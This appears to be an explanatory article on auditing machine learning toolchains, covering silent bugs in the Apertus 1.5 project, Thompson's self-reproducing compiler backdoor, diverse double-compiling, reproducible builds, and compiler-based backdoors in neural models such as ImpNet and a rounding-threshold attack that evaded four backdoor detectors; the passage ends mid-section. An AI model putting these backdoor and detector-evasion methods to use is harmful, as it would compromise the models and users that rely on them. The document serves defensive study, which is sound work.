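# Auditing machine learning toolchains for inherited faults and hidden backdoors

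## What is a model's toolchain, and how can a model inherit a fault from it?

A machine learning model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a description of the calculation that uses them. Software collects the data, adjusts the weights until the model predicts that data well, translates the result into instructions for a particular chip, and runs the model on tests and marks its answers. This software is the model's toolchain. The model or its test score can inherit a defect from any part of the toolchain, even when the model's own source code contains no mistake.

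The purpose of a toolchain audit is to find out whether a model has inherited a fault from its tools. This takes more work than reading the model's code, and it is complicated because two tools can both work correctly and still produce slightly different results.

### One model, from raw data to published score

Apertus 1.5 is a good example because its developers published the weights, data and code, along with a frank account of what went wrong. It is a pair of language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The developers further trained their 2025 Apertus 1.0 models, adding images and sound. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) name the tools they used.

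| Stage | What the tools do | Tools in Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Download material; drop what is private, toxic, badly written or copied from tests | Download scripts, a quality classifier, a "decontamination" script that looks for test questions |
| Tokenizer | Turns text, pictures and sound into sequences of whole numbers (tokens) | One tokenizer each for text, images and audio |
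| Training library | Adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token better | A modified copy of Megatron-LM |
| Distributed-training code | Splits the work over many machines and combines the results | Megatron-LM's parallel modes and network libraries, on up to 512 machines |
| Compiler and numerical kernels | Turn each operation into a small program (a kernel) for the chip | Kernels compiled while the job runs |
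| Package repository | Supplies ready-made software, and later hands out the finished model | NVIDIA's NGC catalogue; the model-sharing site Hugging Face |
| Serving software | Converts the weights to another format and runs the model | A conversion script and two serving programs |
| Evaluation harness | Puts test questions to the model, reads the answers, computes the score | Modified copies of LM Evaluation Harness, LMMs-Eval and VLMEvalKit |

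The package repository supplies software used in every other row of the table. The team ran its training jobs in containers, which are bundles of a program and the libraries it needs. The team built these containers from NVIDIA's ready-made ones and added its own patches.

Things went wrong at several stages, mostly without any error message. The team had to discard the first training run of the smaller model. The training data was scattered across several people's personal directories, with no complete list, and the launch scripts picked up only part of it, leaving out the high-quality English web text, mathematics and computer code. The team had also set the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, too high, so the missing data was not the only cause. The loss on text, the error figure that engineers watch during training, eventually recovered, but the test results did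 not.

The Apertus model inherited a smaller fault from an image collection made elsewhere. Another program had written the collection's captions, and some still contained fragments of the instructions given to that program. The trained model occasionally repeats those instructions. Checks on the data's format and overall averages had missed the fragments. In another case, a bug in the decontamination script deleted an entire dataset because of one suspicious sample, but the team noticed before training began.

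The tools used after training can fail too. The script that converted Apertus for evaluation dropped a setting that governs how the model tracks positions in a long text. Converted models then did worse than the originals, and part of the apparent decline in the model was due to the faulty conversion. The evaluation harness also distorted the score of a competing model, EuroVLM, on a multiple-choice test about diagrams. EuroVLM answered in prose instead of with an option's letter in about three quarters of its replies, but the harness gave credit only for bare letters, so the model scored 15.8 percent. When Xu and colleagues rescored the same replies with a more tolerant answer-reader, the score was 64.3 percent.

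Engineers use the term "silent bug" for a defect like this, where the program finishes normally but the result is wrong. These cases show that silent bugs occur in serious projects, but not how common they are, because they are only the ones that one unusually open team noticed and wrote down.

### Faults, backdoors and theft

Everything in that account was an accident. A "fault" here means an unintended defect in a tool that makes its output wrong. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody put in on purpose and that appears only under a chosen condition, usually when the input contains a pattern called the trigger. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical case, a classifier that handles ordinary inputs normally but mislabels the ones that contain the trigger.

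Faults and backdoors call for different searches. If a fault spoils one answer in a hundred, a test of 1,000 random questions will miss it completely about four times in 100,000, provided the answer key and the harness are right. A backdoor's trigger can be a pattern that nobody would produce by chance, so ordinary testing can go on for years without setting it off. Good test results are therefore decent evidence against frequent faults but very weak evidence against backdoors.

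Some attacks use the toolchain without changing the model. An attacker puts malicious code in a package, and when a developer installs the package, the code copies passwords and access keys from the developer's machine. Attackers have compromised real machine learning packages, but such a compromise does not by itself mean that any model has a backdoor. The theft leaves the model's weights and scores unchanged, although a thief with the right key can later replace the weights or alter a tool.

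### Where a backdoor enters and where a defender can look

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that a tampered compiler inserts, and its map of the toolchain is useful well beyond that attack. The letters A to X mark 24 places where an attacker could insert a backdoor, including the original data (A), the sampling program that picks the order of training examples (F), the training itself (O), several steps inside the compiler (H to K), the hardware (S) and the operating system (W). The numbers 1 to 24 mark places where a defender could look, including the collected data (1), the code for the model's architecture (9), the compiler's source code (10), the trained weights (16), the finished machine code (21), and the model as a "black box" (24), where the defender has only inputs and outputs.

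The letters and the numbers often don't match. In the oldest kind of backdoor attack, an attacker plants bad examples in the training data, and a defender who examines the data might find them. But an attacker can also tamper with the sampling program at F so that harmless examples reach the model in a harmful order. A defender who read the whole dataset would then find nothing wrong.

Another attack enters through the data and the training, and lies dormant in the full-precision weights. It becomes active only when a later tool quantizes the weights, rounding them to fewer digits to save memory. A compiler backdoor like ImpNet enters at I, where the compiler rearranges the model's calculation. The data, architecture code and trained weights are all clean, so a defender can correctly certify each of them and still end up with a backdoored program.

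Clifford and colleagues grade how detectable each known attack is at every inspection point. At a given point, a backdoor may be absent, plainly detectable, detectable in theory but hard to find in practice, present but impossible to detect, or detectable only at a later point. They conclude that some backdoors can be found reliably only at the stage where they enter. A clean result at one inspection point therefore rules out, at best, the backdoors that had entered by then.

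The map's count of twenty-four is better read as a minimum, because the map has gaps. Its makers point out that it omits the compilation of the training code, which offers further openings. It also ends with the model's outputs and so leaves out the evaluation harness, although the EuroVLM score went wrong after the model had answered.

### What makes a check independent

Independent verification is a check whose result does not depend on the tool under suspicion. Suppose an engineer sees poor scores from a model converted with the Apertus conversion script and wonders whether training or conversion is to blame. The engineer can settle the question by running the original weights in the training library, which does not involve the script. Retesting the converted model would not settle it, because every such test runs on the script's output.

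Many checks that look independent are not. If the engineer compared two converted models, both would lack the same setting, so the comparison would not reveal the fault. A fault shared by both sides of a comparison is called a common-mode fault.

Clifford and colleagues give a neat example in their discussion of metamorphic testing, a respectable way of finding compiler bugs. The tester rewrites a model in a way that should not change its meaning, compiles both versions, and looks for differences in what they do. This catches many accidents, because a bug may strike one version and spare the other. A backdoor in the compiler goes into both versions alike, so the two agree, and Clifford and colleagues conclude that the test would find no discrepancy whether or not the compiler was infected. (This is an argument from how the test works; they did not run it as an experiment.)

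Deep learning compilers turn a model's description into fast machine code for particular hardware. Two of them may come from rival companies and still use the same older compiler, such as LLVM, for their last step, so comparing them tests everything except that step. Comparing test scores can have a similar problem. Before adopting a test, the Apertus team reproduced the published scores of other openly released models, and it left out of its reported results any test where it could not. This sensible precaution will catch a mistake in the team's own setup, but if the published score came from the same harness code, a bug in that code would produce the same wrong number twice, and the match would seem to confirm the score.

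So independence comes in degrees, and a claim of independent verification means little unless it specifies which tools the two sides still share.

### Why correct tools disagree in the last digits

An auditor can check a tool by giving the same job to a second, independent tool and comparing the results. With models, rounding usually keeps the results from matching exactly, even when nothing is wrong.

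Computers hold most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. The 32-bit format spends 1 bit on the sign, 8 on the exponent and 23 on the fraction. With an implied leading 1, that makes 24 significant binary digits, enough for every whole number up to 16,777,216. Above that, gaps open. In the neighbourhood of 100 million the format can hold only multiples of 8, and the computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can hold. Now add the same three numbers in two ways:

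(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = **1**

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = **0**

In the second line, the bracket should give −99,999,999. That is not a multiple of 8, so it rounds to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. Neither line contains a bug, because in floating-point arithmetic, unlike ordinary arithmetic, the grouping of a sum can change the result.

A model's calculations consist largely of long sums, which tools regroup for speed. A conventional processor may add a list from end to end. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for this work, may split the list across thousands of lanes and combine the partial sums in a pattern that depends on the hardware, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*. The order can also vary because numerical libraries hold many kernels for the same multiplication and choose among them by chip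 and matrix size, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Developers can enforce one fixed order, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that this slows matrix multiplication, which takes up much of a model's running time, by about 20 percent.

Compilers also regroup arithmetic. Chen and colleagues gave a compiler a toy model that computes 0.1x + 0.3, subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1. The compiler combined the constants in advance, reducing the calculation to 0.1x + 0.2, which is mathematically equivalent and takes fewer steps. But binary fractions cannot represent 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly, so the two versions round at different points and can give different results. Even a × b + c can have two valid results, because some chips round only at the end and others also round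 after the multiplication.

A calculation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bit-for-bit reproducible if every binary digit of the result is also the same on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues stress that the "deterministic mode" in most machine learning libraries provides only determinism. True run-to-run variation on one machine may be fairly rare. In the experiments of *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), it arose only in certain kernels for compressed weights, which add partial sums to the total in whatever order they finish. Otherwise the software, the hardware and the shape of the input fixed the order. However, the shape can change without the user's knowledge because serving software processes many people's requests together.

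Differences in the last digits of a model's numerical outputs usually matter very little for a single answer. Chen and colleagues ran three image classifiers through three compilers on two kinds of chip, testing each combination on 100 random images. In all 18 combinations, the compiled model's outputs differed from the original's by roughly a millionth at most, and the labels were always the same. But 100 images is a small sample. A compiled model that disagreed with its original on 3 percent of images would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of giving the same label on all 100.

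Disagreements occur when two options are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how a tiny difference can then change which word a language model picks, which may change the rest of the text. The Apertus team also found that switching its image tokenizer from 32-bit-style arithmetic to a faster 16-bit format would have changed 7 percent of the tokens, so it kept the slower arithmetic.

Small numerical differences matter more in training, because each update starts from the result of the last. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a multiplication that gave 0.1631 by one route and 0.1621 by another, from identical inputs. These are neighbouring values in the 16-bit format, so the difference is the smallest possible there, but it enters the training calculation and can affect later updates. Two training runs that differ only in this way can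 produce noticeably different models.

Because tools can round in different orders, an auditor can't rely on the simplest test, which is to compare two files digit by digit and treat any mismatch as a warning. The auditor can allow a margin for rounding differences, but a deliberate change small enough to fit within that margin may pass. The alternative is to make every tool round in the same order, which slows them down.

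## Why is reading the source code not enough?

A program's source code does not always show what the program will do. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into an executable, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. A tampered compiler can add instructions that appear nowhere in the source. Auditors therefore also need to compare two files digit by digit, which is a very good test for most ordinary software, though not for models.

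The obvious cure is to recompile the compiler itself from clean source. This fails if the tampered compiler does the recompiling.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made this attack famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He built it up in three steps.

The first step, harmless in itself, is to write a program that outputs a copy of its own source code. Such a program can contain any amount of extra text, which it copies too.

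The second step concerns compilers that compile themselves. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so each new version needs an older one to compile it. Suppose they want to add the symbol \v for a vertical tab. The old executable cannot translate \v, so they first write the tab's numerical code, 11, in the source and compile it. After installing the new executable, they can replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the executable now supplies the number. The source no longer contains the number 11, but every later compiler inherits it from the executable that compiled it.

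Thompson then used the same method to create a backdoor. He added code to the compiler that detected the Unix login program and altered it to accept a second password, which he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added more code that detected the compiler's own source and reinserted both additions, using the self-copying trick from the first step. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted the additions from the source. The source code of both programs was now clean, but anyone who compiled it with the installed compiler got a backdoored login program and a backdoored compiler.

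Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics, an early time-sharing system, but could not give the reference. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, identifies it as a 1974 evaluation by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. They had noticed that recompiling a program erases any change an attacker has made directly to its executable. GNU's *Excerpt from "MULTICS SECURITY EVALUATION VULNERABILITY ANALYSIS"* (2014) describes how they would avoid this by putting the "trap door" in the compiler for PL/I, the language used for most of the system's core. The compiler was also written in PL/I, so the trap door would survive even a complete recompilation.

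The attack takes little code. Thompson kept his, which consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, with file dates from June 1975. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023) describes rerunning it on a simulated Unix machine. The post also includes a modern version for the Go compiler, and this version also survived recompilation from clean source.

Accounts differ on whether anyone caught Thompson's original compiler backdoor. Thompson got another group at Bell Labs to install the compiler, and according to Wheeler's dissertation, nobody ever detected the attack. According to research!rsc, the group noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself, and eventually ended up with a clean one. Thompson recalled in 2023 that the group broke the backdoor without finding out what it was. In every account, the source code did not reveal the backdoor.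 The compiler grew because of a bug in the backdoor, which a more careful attacker would have avoided.

This attack matters for auditing even if it is rare, because it defeats the most natural audit, which is to read the source and rebuild. research!rsc points out that attackers have far easier ways in, since people routinely install strangers' code that almost nobody has checked.

### Diverse double-compiling

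The defence is to use a second compiler. The programmer Henry Spencer outlined the idea in a few sentences, and David A. Wheeler later worked it out in his doctoral dissertation, where he called it diverse double-compiling.

Write c(s, B) for the executable that results from compiling source s with compiler B. Let A be the suspect compiler executable, s the source code that supposedly produced it, and T a second compiler from a different origin. The test is then:

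1. Compile the source with the second compiler: X = c(s, T)
2. Compile the same source again with the result: Y = c(s, X)
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

Thompson's compiler makes a good worked example. In the 2023 rerun, the clean compiler executable, G, was 10,724 bytes long, and the backdoored one, E, was 12,918. Both came with the same clean source s. An auditor might first try compiling s with the suspect compiler to see whether it regenerates itself. It does in both cases:

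c(s, G) = G  
c(s, E) = E

So this check cannot tell them apart. Now suppose that the auditor has an unrelated C compiler, T. (This part is hypothetical, since the rerun did not include such a test.) The first compilation gives X = c(s, T). X is a different file from G, but it carries out the same source code, and it has no backdoor because E played no part in making it. The second compilation therefore gives:

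c(s, X) = G

The files match if the suspect was G, but the test fails if it was E, because one file is 10,724 bytes and the other is 12,918.

Two compilers never produce the same executable, as people often object, but the test doesn't need them to. Wheeler's example is a short C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will almost certainly turn it into different executables, but both must print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another executable. X and G are different translations of the same compiler, so they should give the same output when run on the same input. T can even produce code for a different kind of processor. In *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler counts that as an advantage because it makes the two sides more independent.

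The example assumes that the compiler compiled itself. Many compilers are instead compiled by an earlier version or a different compiler, called the "parent". In the general form of the test, the auditor compiles the parent's source, s_P, with T, then uses the result to compile the suspect's source, s_A. The final output, c(s_A, c(s_P, T)), should equal the suspect.

### How far the second compiler has to be trusted

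T only has to compile one source file or set of files correctly, once. It can be slow, lack most features, or even contain a backdoor of its own. If T had to be perfect, the test would be rather pointless, since everyone could just use T. Wheeler uses "trusted" to mean only that the auditor has good reason to believe that nothing hidden in T affects this particular test.

If T contains a backdoor that affects the test, Y will normally differ from A, and the auditor will have a mismatch to investigate. To get a false pass, an attacker must make both routes produce the same corrupted executable. This is much harder than corrupting one compiler, particularly because the auditor can choose T after the attack, write a small compiler for the test, or repeat the test with several compilers.

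A serious objection to the test comes from research on software reliability. John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that different developers had written to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Two compilers might also share mistakes. Wheeler replies that nobody writes a self-copying backdoor by accident, let alone the same one twice, and that the test concerns only one pair of source files, not every possible input. This seems right for backdoors, but the reply is weaker for ordinary faults. Wheeler accepts that the test would miss a common-mode fault, meaning a bug that made both compilers go wrong identically.

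Wheeler also gives a three-part formal proof, which he checked with an automated theorem prover. The first part shows that if Y equals A, then A corresponds exactly to its source. It assumes that T compiles the parent's source correctly and that this source describes a compiler able to translate s_A. The second part shows that Y and A will always be equal under normal conditions, so an honest compiler can pass the test. This also assumes that the parent compiler is deterministic and portable, meaning that it gives the same output for the same input wherever it runs. The third part supports the second part's premise that the parent's executable matches its source, by tracing that executable back to a compiler one generation earlier.

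Only the second part of the proof assumes determinism. This tells an auditor that if a compiler inserts the time of day into its output, the test may raise a false alarm but will not produce a false pass. A false pass requires a more serious problem, such as a corrupted comparison program, a tampered machine, or source files swapped before the test began.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers: tcc, a small C compiler; two small Lisp compilers, one of them deliberately malicious; and GCC, the GNU project's large C compiler, which much of the world's software depends on. The malicious compiler was included to show that the method catches an attack. The work on tcc also uncovered an ordinary defect in how it handled 8-bit values. Before the method succeeded on GCC, many attempts that should have worked failed, and Wheeler acknowledges a colleague's help with them and with finding out why.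 Four compilers is a small sample, but the success with GCC shows that the method can work on a large, widely used compiler.

Passing the diverse double-compiling test means that a compiler's executable corresponds to its source, not that the source is harmless. If a programmer writes a backdoor into the source, both compilations will include it and the test will pass. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which was found in 2016 to be quietly adding calls to a data-collection function to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not typically detect that. Somebody still has to read the source of the compiler, and of its parent compiler if that is different. The test helps because it lets them read source, which is a normal job for programmers, instead of a large executable, which is close to impossible to read.

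### Rebuilding a whole system

These comparisons work only if irrelevant details don't change the output. In the rerun of Thompson's compiler, two copies of the backdoored executable differed in six bytes, only because each contained the name of its source file and those names differed. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, build environment and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. In *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), the most common reasons that builds fail to reproduce are timestamps, followed by build folder names.

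Reproducible builds were once a hobby, but Debian, a version of Linux with tens of thousands of packages, now requires them. In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a package out of the next release if it is new and nobody can reproduce it, or if it used to be reproducible and no longer is. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now, and maintainers can request exceptions. The same month, independent rebuilds of the forthcoming release matched the distributed files for 97.2 percent of packages for standard 64-bit PCs, with 512 source packages failing. The figure for the existing stable release was 95.6 percent. Other organisations are also working towards reproducibility. Reproducible Builds (2025), the project that coordinates much of this work, reported that it had become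 an official goal for SUSE's commercial version of Linux, and that Google had started a project called OSS Rebuild.

A successful rebuild is good evidence that nobody tampered with the file on the build server or on its way to the user, but it is no evidence against Thompson's attack. Debian's rebuilders recreate the original build environment, including the compiler. If that compiler has a backdoor, every rebuilder will get the same backdoored file, and the rebuilds will still count as successful.

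Bootstrappable builds address this by removing executables that people have to take on faith. A Linux distribution traditionally starts from a set of ready-made tools, which it uses to compile everything else. The manual for Guix, one such distribution, puts their combined size at about 250 megabytes and describes auditing them as next to impossible. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how the Guix developers replaced most of these tools in 2023 with a 357-byte program, which is small enough for a patient person to check by hand. The program does little more than turn pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. It builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on up to a simple C compiler, then tcc, then old versions of GCC, and eventually more than 22,000 packages.

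When Guix announced the achievement, a separate 25-megabyte program still directed the early builds, the chain worked only on PC-type processors, and the Linux kernel remained an open problem. The chain is also easy to break. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, so the Guix developers must first build older versions that a plain C compiler can compile. Diverse double-compiling is the alternative for a compiler that cannot be traced back this way.

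### Which machine learning tools can meet the conditions

The formula c(s_A, c(s_P, T)) also applies when the suspect program is not a compiler. Let A be a distributed copy of the training library PyTorch, with source s_A, and let s_P be the source of GCC. An auditor could compile GCC with an unrelated compiler T, such as Clang, use the result to build PyTorch, and compare that build with A. The auditor would still need to get the source of every component and make the build reproducible.

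PyTorch's source is public, but the build is complicated. When the Guix developer Ludovic Courtès began packaging it, he found mostly C++ behind the Python surface, and bundled copies of 41 other projects, according to LWN's *Courtès* (2021). The result can also depend on what other software is installed on the machine. *This Shit is Hard*, the software company Chainguard's account of rebuilding PyTorch, describes how the build checks for Triton, an open-source compiler for GPU programs. If Triton is present, the finished package will require that version of it; otherwise, the build omits the requirement and many tests fail. Triton in turn needs a copy of the LLVM compiler that the builder has made from one exact revision of LLVM's source. A reproducible build may still be possible, but it requires recording and recreating a great deal.

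GPUs make it harder to build machine learning tools from source. As of April 2025, Guix's *python-pytorch* package, which Guix builds from source, had no GPU support, so it was of little use for training large models. The prospects are best with AMD's chips, because AMD's GPU software, ROCm, is open source. In March 2025 a Debian contributor built some of PyTorch's AMD components, but found that the central library would need more work on Debian's copy of ROCm (Debian, 2025). By July, Debian had a service that tested such packages on real AMD GPUs (Kastner, 2025, *ci.rocm.debian.net*). Fedora, another Linux distribution, had moved faster, and its development version already had both PyTorch 2.7 and ROCm 6.4 in May 2025 (Fedora, *ai-ml-sig* meeting notes).

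NVIDIA's software is the largest obstacle. NVIDIA distributes its main CUDA libraries, such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for neural network operations, in compiled form without the full source. Without source code, an auditor has nothing to compile and cannot begin the test. Clang can compile CUDA programs into an intermediate language called PTX, but the usual tool for turning PTX into machine code is also NVIDIA's and closed-source. Triton normally uses the same tool when it compiles for NVIDIA chips, so an auditor may be able to verify Triton itself but not the code that reaches the GPU. This gap matters because a machine learning compiler can put a backdoor directly into a model.

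AMD's libraries perform many of the same operations as NVIDIA's, but they are different programs built from different source code. Even a close match between their results and NVIDIA's would therefore provide no evidence about whether NVIDIA's executables correspond to NVIDIA's source.

Wheeler notes that not every user of a compiler needs its source, because outside parties can do the test for them. Instead of publishing the source, NVIDIA could give it in confidence to several independent auditors, who could publish the results. Everyone else would have to trust the auditors, but an attacker would have to deceive every auditor as well as NVIDIA.

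### Why a trained model is harder to check than a program

Training resembles compilation, with the data and training code as the source and the weights as the executable. Let K be the compiled training program, d the data, and r(d, K) the resulting weights. An auditor could rebuild the training program with independent tools to get K′, then compare r(d, K′) with the published weights.

This comparison works for a compiler because its source code determines the output exactly. The source code of a training program usually does not. It leaves the order of the additions open, so K and K′ can both be correct and still produce different weights. Wheeler's assumption that the parent is deterministic and portable no longer holds. An exact match would still be strong evidence, but a mismatch would give the auditor almost no information, since honest developers would produce mismatches too. Forcing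 one order of arithmetic would make the comparison useful again, but the auditor would still have to pay for repeating the training run.

An exact match would also be less useful for a model than for a program. When a compiler passes this test, a programmer can learn what it does by reading the source. Nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its training data that way, even with unlimited access. The Apertus developers had all of their own data and still missed the stray instructions in their image captions. If someone has planted a backdoor in the data, a perfect rerun will reproduce it.

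## Can a compiler put a backdoor into a clean model?

Yes, researchers have shown two ways to do it. An attacker can tamper with a deep learning compiler so that it adds a backdoor to the models it compiles. An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well before compilation and badly afterwards, because of changes the official compiler makes in its normal operation. An auditor has to deal with both attacks, because inspecting a model's weights doesn't help against the first and verifying the compiler doesn't help against the second.

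### A compiler that adds a hidden branch

ImpNet, the compiler backdoor that Clifford and colleagues built in 2022, is the machine learning version of Thompson's attack. The compiler has to detect what sort of model it is compiling, such as an image or text model, so that it can add a suitable trigger, whereas Thompson's compiler had to detect the Unix login program. The team drew this comparison in *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

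The experiment used a modified copy of TVM, an open-source compiler popular in industry. TVM first turns a model into a computation graph, which lists the model's operations and shows which ones feed into which. The modified version adds a small branch to this graph that checks each input for the trigger. If the trigger is present, the branch replaces the model's answer with one the attacker chose; otherwise, the model's answer passes through unchanged.

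ImpNet worked on every triggered input and didn't affect accuracy on clean ones. Most of the earlier backdoors in the comparison missed some triggered inputs or slightly reduced accuracy, although the figures come from different models and datasets. ImpNet is reliable because its branch is an ordinary if-then rule in a program, whereas many older backdoors depend on a model learning to respond to the trigger, which it does imperfectly. The rule doesn't use the weights, so retraining the model won't remove it, and the compiler will add it again the next time the model is compiled.

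An attacker could publish models that are already compiled, distribute a tampered compiler executable, or contribute a component with the backdoor in its source code to a legitimate compiler project. Diverse double-compiling can expose only the tampered executable. It does not detect backdoors in source code, and someone who downloads a compiled model has no compiler to test. Clifford and colleagues worked on their own copy of TVM, so their experiment doesn't show whether TVM's developers would have accepted a backdoored component.

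### Why testing doesn't find the trigger

Black-box testing can detect the backdoor only if the tester finds the trigger, by luck or by search. Clifford and colleagues measure how hard this is by the trigger's entropy, which they define as the number of yes-or-no guesses somebody must get right to identify the trigger if they already know its general style. Each correct guess halves the possibilities, so a trigger with n bits of entropy is one of 2ⁿ candidates.

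The image trigger has 300 bits of entropy, so there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) candidates. A computer that had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 2⁸⁹. The chance that an ordinary test image contains the trigger by accident is also negligible.

The text trigger is much weaker, with just over 22 bits, or nearly five million candidates. That is enough to keep it from appearing in ordinary writing by chance, and a search of the whole of Wikipedia found no match. But a defender who knew the trigger's style could try every candidate in about 80 minutes at 1,000 texts a second. Clifford and colleagues say only that 22 bits will fend off a "casual defender". The attacker is better protected by the defender not knowing which of many possible styles the trigger uses.

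The remaining option is to read the machine code. Clifford and colleagues examined an infected text model with Ghidra, a tool for reverse-engineering executables. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. Three extra functions had names that hinted at the backdoor, but an attacker who supplies compiled models can remove such names, and 114 functions in the program already had only generic ones. The researchers think only someone who knows exactly what the attack looks like could find the backdoor. An auditor with a clean copy of the same compiler could expose the extra code by compiling the model again and comparing the two executables, but would first need to know that the copy was clean, which is the original problem.

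Every defence against ImpNet that they considered has a serious cost or a way round it:

- **Running the model twice**, once with slight random noise added to the input, could destroy the trigger in one run and reveal a suspicious difference. This doubles the computation, and the attacker could design a trigger that survives noise.
- **Compiling each layer separately** would stop the compiler from seeing both the model's input and its final output. The attacker could respond by passing the trigger along from layer to layer.
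- **Auditing the compiler's source** could find a backdoor in a contributed component, but only if somebody reads it line by line. Automatic tools look for errors such as memory faults, and the backdoor is perfectly valid code.
- **Signing the compiled model** proves who released it, but an honest publisher can sign a file that an infected compiler produced.

Clifford and colleagues advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and any closed compiler that nobody can verify, and they accept that this may make models slower.

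### When is a compiled model still the same model?

Chen and colleagues asked whether an official, unmodified compiler could also produce a backdoor. To answer this, they had to say what it means for compilation to preserve a model. A classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the label with the highest. If M(x) stands for the original model's scores on an input x, and C(x) for the compiled model's, there are three possible standards:

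1. **Semantic equivalence:** M(x) = C(x) for every possible input. All the scores are identical.
2. **Decision equivalence:** M(x) and C(x) have the same highest-scoring label for every possible input. The scores may differ slightly.
3. **Observable decision equivalence:** the labels agree for every input in a finite sample, usually a random one.

Rounding normally rules out semantic equivalence. Most users would accept decision equivalence, but nobody can test every input, so they settle for agreement on a sample.

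In Chen and colleagues' tests, one clean image classifier agreed with its compiled version on all 100 random images but on only 99.94 percent of the full test set of 10,000, so about six images got different labels. Even a perfect score on 10,000 images would leave almost all possible images untested, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms. Such a score would still be good evidence about ordinary images, since the true rate of disagreement among them would probably be below 0.03 percent, but it would be very little evidence about images that an attacker had designed.

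A little algebra shows which inputs are at risk. Suppose that compilation changes no score on a given input by more than δ, and that the original model's top score beats the runner-up by a margin m. At worst, the top score falls by δ and the runner-up rises by δ. The label therefore cannot change if

m > 2δ.

A label flips only if the margin is tiny or the numerical change, δ, is unusually large. For ordinary inputs, δ is very small, so flips are rare. An attacker who wants to cause flips reliably can make δ larger.

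### How a rounding difference becomes a backdoor

In the attack that Chen and colleagues designed, the attacker publishes a model on a site such as Hugging Face. The victim downloads it, tests it, finds nothing wrong, and compiles it with an official compiler. The attacker never tampers with the compiler. Whether the model is "clean" depends partly on the definition, because it behaves properly in every test before compilation, but the attacker chose its weights.

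The attack relies on activation functions, which work rather like switches in a neural network. Many of them output zero for any value below a threshold and pass larger values on. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a triggered input produces 0.4999999 in the original model and 0.5000001 in the compiled one. The switch stays off in the original model but turns on in the compiled one. The attacker trains the later layers to output the target label when the switch is on. Clean inputs stay below the threshold in both versions, so the model classifies them normally.

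Chen and colleagues tried this on six image classifiers, using three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, for a total of 36 combinations. Before compilation, adding the trigger to a picture produced the attacker's label about as often as chance would, which is around 10 percent of the time with ten labels. After compilation, it did so every time in 20 of the 36 combinations and at least 96.6 percent of the time in the rest. The paper's abstract rounds this up to 100 percent. On clean images, the original and compiled versions agreed at least 99.9 percent of the time, much as they would for a model without a backdoor. The prepared models were up to about three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but a victim who has never seen the clean version would have no reason to notice.

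The attack also worked with two other compilers, and on small text models it succeeded about 99 percent of the time. An attacker can limit it to one combination of compiler and hardware. One model produced the target label 99.8 percent of the time when PyTorch compiled it for a GPU, but only at chance level in the other five combinations. Testing a compiled version is therefore not enough if the deployed version comes from a different compiler.

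The researchers also ran four backdoor detectors: Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger; SCAn and MM-BD, which check for statistical anomalies; and STRIP, which alters inputs and measures how the outputs change. All four gave the prepared models roughly the same scores as clean models, while a conventional backdoor scored as more suspicious. This is a problem for anyone who scans models when they download them. But Chen and colleagues ran the detectors only before compilation, when the trigger did nothing and there was little to detect, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught the active backdoor. Some of the detectors would be hard to run on a compiled model, which usually lacks the means to trace how each input affects the output. STRIP should be easier because it needs only inputs and outputs.

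The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at a leading security conference, according to Columbia University's *Security Research Recognized at IEEE S&P 2026*.

### "Natural triggers" in popular models

The paper's most alarming claim is about models that no attacker had prepared. Chen and colleagues compiled 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face with PyTorch on a GPU and reported "natural triggers" in 31 of them. The experiment does not show that compilers have put backdoors into a third of popular models.

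The researchers digitally altered 100 photographs until a model's top two scores were almost equal. This made m, in the inequality above, so small that an ordinary rounding difference could exceed it. When the original and compiled models chose different labels for a picture, the researchers replaced its less important parts with random values, continuing as long as at least 80 percent of the random versions still caused a disagreement. They called whatever remained a trigger.

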